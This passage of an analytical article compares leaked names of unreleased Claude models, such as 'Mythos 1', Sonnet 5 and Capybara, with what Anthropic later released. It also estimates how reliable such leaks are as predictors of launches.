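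Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2. Enterprise customers can use the model through the product without joining either verification programme. Claude Security also monitors repositories as the code changes and tracks whether customers have fixed the flaws it found.

### The May report compared with the releases

Several parts of the May report resemble something Anthropic later released, but that doesn't prove the text in the code referred to that release. Proof would require further evidence, such as a statement from Anthropic or a copy of the program showing the May text beside the released model's identifier. The announcements of 9 June and 21 August mention neither "Mythos 1" nor the sighting.

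Some of the matches would also have been likely without the leaked text. Anthropic had already said it aimed to release a Mythos-class model publicly, and a model with strong coding skills would almost certainly appear in Claude Code. Claude Security was an equally obvious place for a model known for finding vulnerabilities.

Testing Catalog's article also reported a rumour that Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4.8 and suggested that a launch in the coming weeks would fit the company's schedule. Anthropic released a model with that name five days later. No released model matches the name "Mythos 1" this closely.

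The August scans are the closest match to the leaked string, because they brought a model named Mythos into one of the two products it mentioned. But they came 90 days after the report, and Anthropic had launched a new model and dealt with a government suspension in the meantime. The string offered "access to the Claude Mythos model", whereas Anthropic designed the scans to withhold direct access. If the string was meant for approved customers, Anthropic may have dropped the feature, or Fable 5 may have taken its place in Claude Code, but the public record doesn't show whether either happened.

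It is also hard to judge the accuracy of the preview label, because The Decoder described Mythos 5 as "no longer in preview" while AWS kept the label. Access was restricted regardless of the label.

The ratings in the table's last column measure only how well the report matches later events, not how likely it is that the May text referred to them.

| Element | Report of 23 May | What happened | When | Match |
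|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mythos 1 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Family name only |
| Identifier | claude-mythos-1-preview | The released identifiers were claude-fable-5 and claude-mythos-5 | 9 June | None |
| Claude Code | Access to "the Claude Mythos model" | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, became available; the later Claude Security scans gave no Mythos access there | 9 June, and again from 1 July; scans from 21 August | Class of model, but not the name |
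| Claude Security | Access to "the Claude Mythos model" | Enterprise scans ran on Mythos 5, but customers could not prompt it | 21 August | Close, except for direct access |
| Dashboard | Found vulnerabilities, 7-day and 30-day charts, deeper triage results | Claude Security tracked whether customers had fixed flaws; the August announcement mentions no charts | Reported in November | Similar purpose; charts unconfirmed |
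| Preview status | "preview" in the identifier | Anthropic dropped the word but kept Mythos 5 restricted; AWS still called it a Preview | 9 June | Restriction, but not Anthropic's label |
| Wider access | Mythos moving closer to public release | Fable 5 went on general sale; security teams could apply for Mythos 5.1 | 9 June, with a break from 12 June to 1 July; 6 October | Yes for the model class, but Anthropic had already announced this aim |

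## Other leaks of unreleased Claude models and how they turned out

Names of unreleased Claude models had leaked several times before the May report, and another appeared soon after it. For five cases from the first half of 2026, it is possible to compare the leak with what Anthropic then released. One was a clear miss, and Testing Catalog was among the sites that got it wrong. (The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April was a different kind of event, because Anthropic had already announced the model and there was no release left to predict.)

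### Sonnet 5 and the date of 3 February

Over the weekend before 3 February 2026, a screenshot of what looked like an error log from Google Cloud's Vertex AI spread on X. It contained the identifier "claude-sonnet-5@20260203". Anthropic's newest Sonnet at the time was 4.5, and many people read the eight digits as a launch date. In an article dated 4 February, *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, Çıtak (2026) still wrote that the model might launch on 3 February.

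Çıtak thought the format made the identifier more credible, because Google Cloud's identifier for Opus 4.5, "claude-opus-4-5@20251101", had the same format. But a forger could have copied it. The digits are also not necessarily a launch date. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Model Lineage 2026* gives the release date of Opus 4.5 as 24 November 2025, 23 days after the date in its identifier.

Intelligibberish suggested that the digits were the date of a build or a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model. This explanation also has a problem, because the screenshot was circulating before 3 February, when no build from that date could have existed. The digits could have been a planned date, or the screenshot could have been fake. Çıtak noted that the image did not prove anyone had seen the underlying log.

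Testing Catalog's *Anthropic is about to drop Sonnet 5 during Super Bowl week* said under the headline that the model was "launching this week", but the body said it was unclear whether the date meant a public launch or an internal checkpoint. The site's May report also paired a firm headline with hedged text. The February article included a game and a web page that a user had supposedly made with Sonnet 5. If they were genuine, they showed that a test version was already running, but not when Anthropic would release it.

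Ben Taleb Jr. tested model names on Google's servers. A made-up model name returned error 404, the web code for something that doesn't exist, while "Sonnet 5" returned 403, the code for something restricted. Windows Report's *Claude Sonnet 5 Rumored to Be Faster and Cheaper, Leaks Claim* mistakenly cited a 404 error as a sign that Google already had the model.

The model Anthropic released that week was Opus 4.6, which became generally available on Google Cloud on 5 February, as Gerstenhaber announced in *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI* (2026). The next Sonnet, released on 17 February according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, was version 4.6. Latent Space's newsletter *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) noted that Anthropic had chosen this release despite many rumours of a Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, 147 days after the rumoured date. Axios' *Anthropic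 debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) compared its performance with that of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic did not release until May.

The leaked model may have been Sonnet 4.6 under an earlier name. Sonnet 5 was rumoured to have a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of a million tokens, and Anthropic offered Sonnet 4.6 with a window of that size in beta. But the build Testing Catalog described had a window of only 128,000 tokens, though the site expected this to change. Sonnet 5 was also rumoured to score above 80.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, while a post collected by Latent Space put Sonnet 4.6 at 79.6% on a version of the test. Even if they were the same model, the leaked name was wrong, and the release came nine days after the Super Bowl.

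WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Sonnet 5* made the strongest claim, stating that the model had "officially launched on February 3, 2026" and was available from Anthropic. By May, the company was telling developers on its blog not to treat an identifier in source code as a launch.

### The draft announcement of Mythos

On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could retrieve them. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the content management system for Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. The website didn't show the unpublished files, but the system would return them to anyone who sent it the right request. Anthropic blamed "human error" in the configuration.

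One of the files was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. It was laid out as a web page, with headings and a publication date, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, which belonged to a new tier above Opus. It planned to give a small group of organisations access first, so that defenders could strengthen their code before attackers had similar models. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

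When Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new general-purpose model with early-access customers, but the statements Fortune quoted did not include the model's name. Two versions of the post later surfaced online, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They differed only in the model's name, which was "Mythos" in the first version and "Capybara" in the second. Whoever changed the name in the second version missed the subtitle, which still said "Claude Mythos". The final name was Mythos, as in the earlier draft.

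Twelve days after the Fortune report, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations for defensive work, much as it had planned in the draft. Anthropic had also written in the draft that it was trying to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". In June it put Fable 5 on general sale at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The lower price is consistent with that aim, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5 was cheaper to run.

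### Capybara in the source code of Claude Code

On 31 March, five days after the draft became public, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak contained about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had apparently uploaded the original code to NPM, a platform where developers share and update software, instead of only the finished version that computers run. The company called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error".

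This was a leak of private source code. It was still recent in May, which may help explain why Mint's account made the "Mythos 1" findings sound like another one.

Nolan reported that the name in the code was Capybara. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX who had also examined the leaked documents, took this as further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch the model. Anthropic did announce it a week later. Paz also thought Anthropic would probably release a "fast" and a "slow" version, because the model seemed to have a larger context window. But Anthropic announced only one Mythos-class model in April, and the two it released in June differed in their safeguards, not their speed.

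Capybara is a precedent for "Mythos 1". Nobody disputed that the code was Anthropic's, and the launch was only a week away, yet Anthropic never sold a model called Capybara. The identifier "claude-mythos-1-preview" could likewise have been genuine, and could even have referred to a model Anthropic was about to release, without "Mythos 1" being the planned product name.

### The Opus 4.8 rumour

Testing Catalog's May article reported a rumour that Opus 4.8 could launch "in the coming weeks" and that selected partners were already evaluating it. The article quoted no identifier or string for the model and showed no screenshot. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, five days after the article.

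The article's claim about Opus 4.8 had the least visible evidence but came true most exactly. The name was easy to guess because the previous three Opus models were 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. The timing was a little harder to predict. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 came 70 days after that. Another 70-day gap would have put Opus 4.8 on 25 June, but Anthropic released it after 42 days.

The early release makes it more likely that Testing Catalog had a real tip from someone who knew about the partners' tests. But "in the coming weeks" would also have been correct if Anthropic had waited until 25 June, so the release coming four weeks sooner is only weak evidence that the prediction was well informed. Axios and other outlets reported the launch without mentioning a rumour, and nothing public confirms that partners had been testing the model on 23 May.

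### "Claude-Mythos-5" on a model tracker

A few days after Anthropic announced the Project Glasswing expansion on 2 June, the name "Claude-Mythos-5" appeared in Model Finder, a tool that lists newly detected AI models on a Discord server. TheWinCentral, a news site that mainly covers Microsoft, put the sighting at about 12:51 UTC but did not give the day. The entry had a badge marking it as new, and somebody soon moved it to the trash.

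The listing contained no technical details, and TheWinCentral did not explain where the tracker had found the name. It is also unclear who removed the entry. If the people running the tracker removed it, its removal is not evidence of Anthropic's plans, unlike the removal of an option from Anthropic's own product.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, within a week of the sighting. The name the tracker had reported was correct, including the number. It was harder to predict than Opus 4.8, because the only Mythos model announced until then had no number and the latest leaks had used "Mythos 1" and "Oceanus". However, Polymarket had listed "Claude Mythos 5" among its examples a month earlier.

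The tracker entry did not show who would be allowed to use the model, or that a public version would come out under another name. TheWinCentral offered five possible explanations, including a full public rollout, an enterprise-only model and a placeholder with no launch planned. None was quite right. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to approved organisations and sold the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5, which does not appear in TheWinCentral's article.

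### How the cases compare

| Leak | Source | Time to release | Name | Date | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, about 1 February | Screenshot of a cloud log | About five months | Right in June; wrong for the February releases | Wrong | Not in the log |
| Draft announcement, 26 March | Document | 12 days | Mythos right, Capybara wrong | None reported | Right |
| Claude Code, 31 March | Source code | 7 days | Wrong (Capybara) | None reported | None reported |
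| Opus 4.8, 23 May | Rumour about partners' tests | 5 days | Right | Right, but vague | Not specified |
| Mythos 5, early June | Listing on a model tracker | Less than a week | Right | None | Not in the listing |

The draft announcement was the only leak that correctly described who would get the model, because Anthropic had written out its plan and the reasons for it. Log entries and menu labels serve other purposes and don't need to include the plan. The string about "access to the Claude Mythos model", reported in May, named two products but not the customers who would be able to use the model there.

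Only the Sonnet 5 leak led people to expect a release on a particular day, and they were wrong. Fortune reported that the Mythos draft contained a publication date but did not say what it was. The other leaks included no date. Traces on Google Cloud were no more useful for predicting release dates. Users found the Opus 4.7 entry on or just before launch day, and Taleb's test gave the same result for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, which came out almost five months apart.

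Anthropic's public response is a poor guide to whether a leak is accurate. The company confirmed both March leaks after Fortune contacted it about files that were plainly its own. It made no public comment on Sonnet 5 in February, and the predicted launch didn't happen. It also made no public comment on the "Claude-Mythos-5" listing before a model of that name came out. Its silence about "Mythos 1" in May therefore didn't show whether a model of that name would be released.

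### Why there is no reliable hit rate

How many of the five leaks were right depends almost entirely on the rule for counting. If Anthropic only had to release some new Claude model within a month, all five were right, including the Sonnet 5 leak, because Opus 4.6 was released within days. If the next model had to have the leaked name, three were right: the Mythos draft, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, although the draft's second version had the wrong name. If the name, release day and form of access all had to be correct, none of the leaks was right.

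Five cases are also too few to show how often leaks are right. If they were a random sample of all leaks and three were hits, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the cases are neither random nor independent. For example, the draft and the source code were about the same model.

Misses are also much harder to find than hits. A launch reminds people of the leak that preceded it, but when no product appears, there is usually no particular day for a site to report that its story was wrong. The Sonnet 5 leak is an exception because it had a date attached and many sites covered it. TheWinCentral mentioned that earlier tracker discoveries had not always led to announcements, but gave no examples. Searching for old leaks by the names of released models will mostly turn up the ones that were right.

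Some leaks can't be judged right or wrong. "Oceanus" never became a product name, but it may have been the internal name of a model that Anthropic released six days later. If Anthropic cancels a model before launch, outsiders can't distinguish a true report of it from a false report.

Anthropic was also releasing models so often that a vague prediction had a good chance of coming true by luck. Tech Jacks Solutions counts seven releases from 24 November 2025 to 9 June 2026, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The gaps between them were 73, 12, 49, 9, 42 and 12 days, a total of 197. Suppose that on each of those days somebody predicted a new Claude model within six weeks, or 42 days. In each gap, the prediction would have been right on at most the last 42 days:

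(42 + 12 + 42 + 9 + 42 + 12) / 197 = 159 / 197 ≈ 81%

Someone with no inside information could therefore have been right about four times out of five. Leaks are only informative about timing if they are right more often than that, or if the leaked details are more specific than the arrival of a new model. Releases have remained frequent since then. Anthropic's 2026 release notes list Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September as the second model in the 5.5 family, followed by Haiku 5.5.

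Vague rumours about features are also easy to score as correct. In February, people claimed that Sonnet 5 would have a "Dev Team" mode, in which the model creates several helper agents to work in parallel. Axios reported that when Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 in May, it added a feature that lets Claude run several agents at once. A generous scorer could call the rumour correct, but the feature arrived almost four months later with a different model, and Claude Code could already use helper agents when the rumour began.

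To calculate a meaningful hit rate, someone would have to record every leaked name when it first appeared, along with a deadline and a rule for what counted as a match. Testing Catalog's "confirmed", "testing" and "rumor" labels would be a good start, because someone could use them to check whether its confirmed reports prove accurate more often than its rumors.
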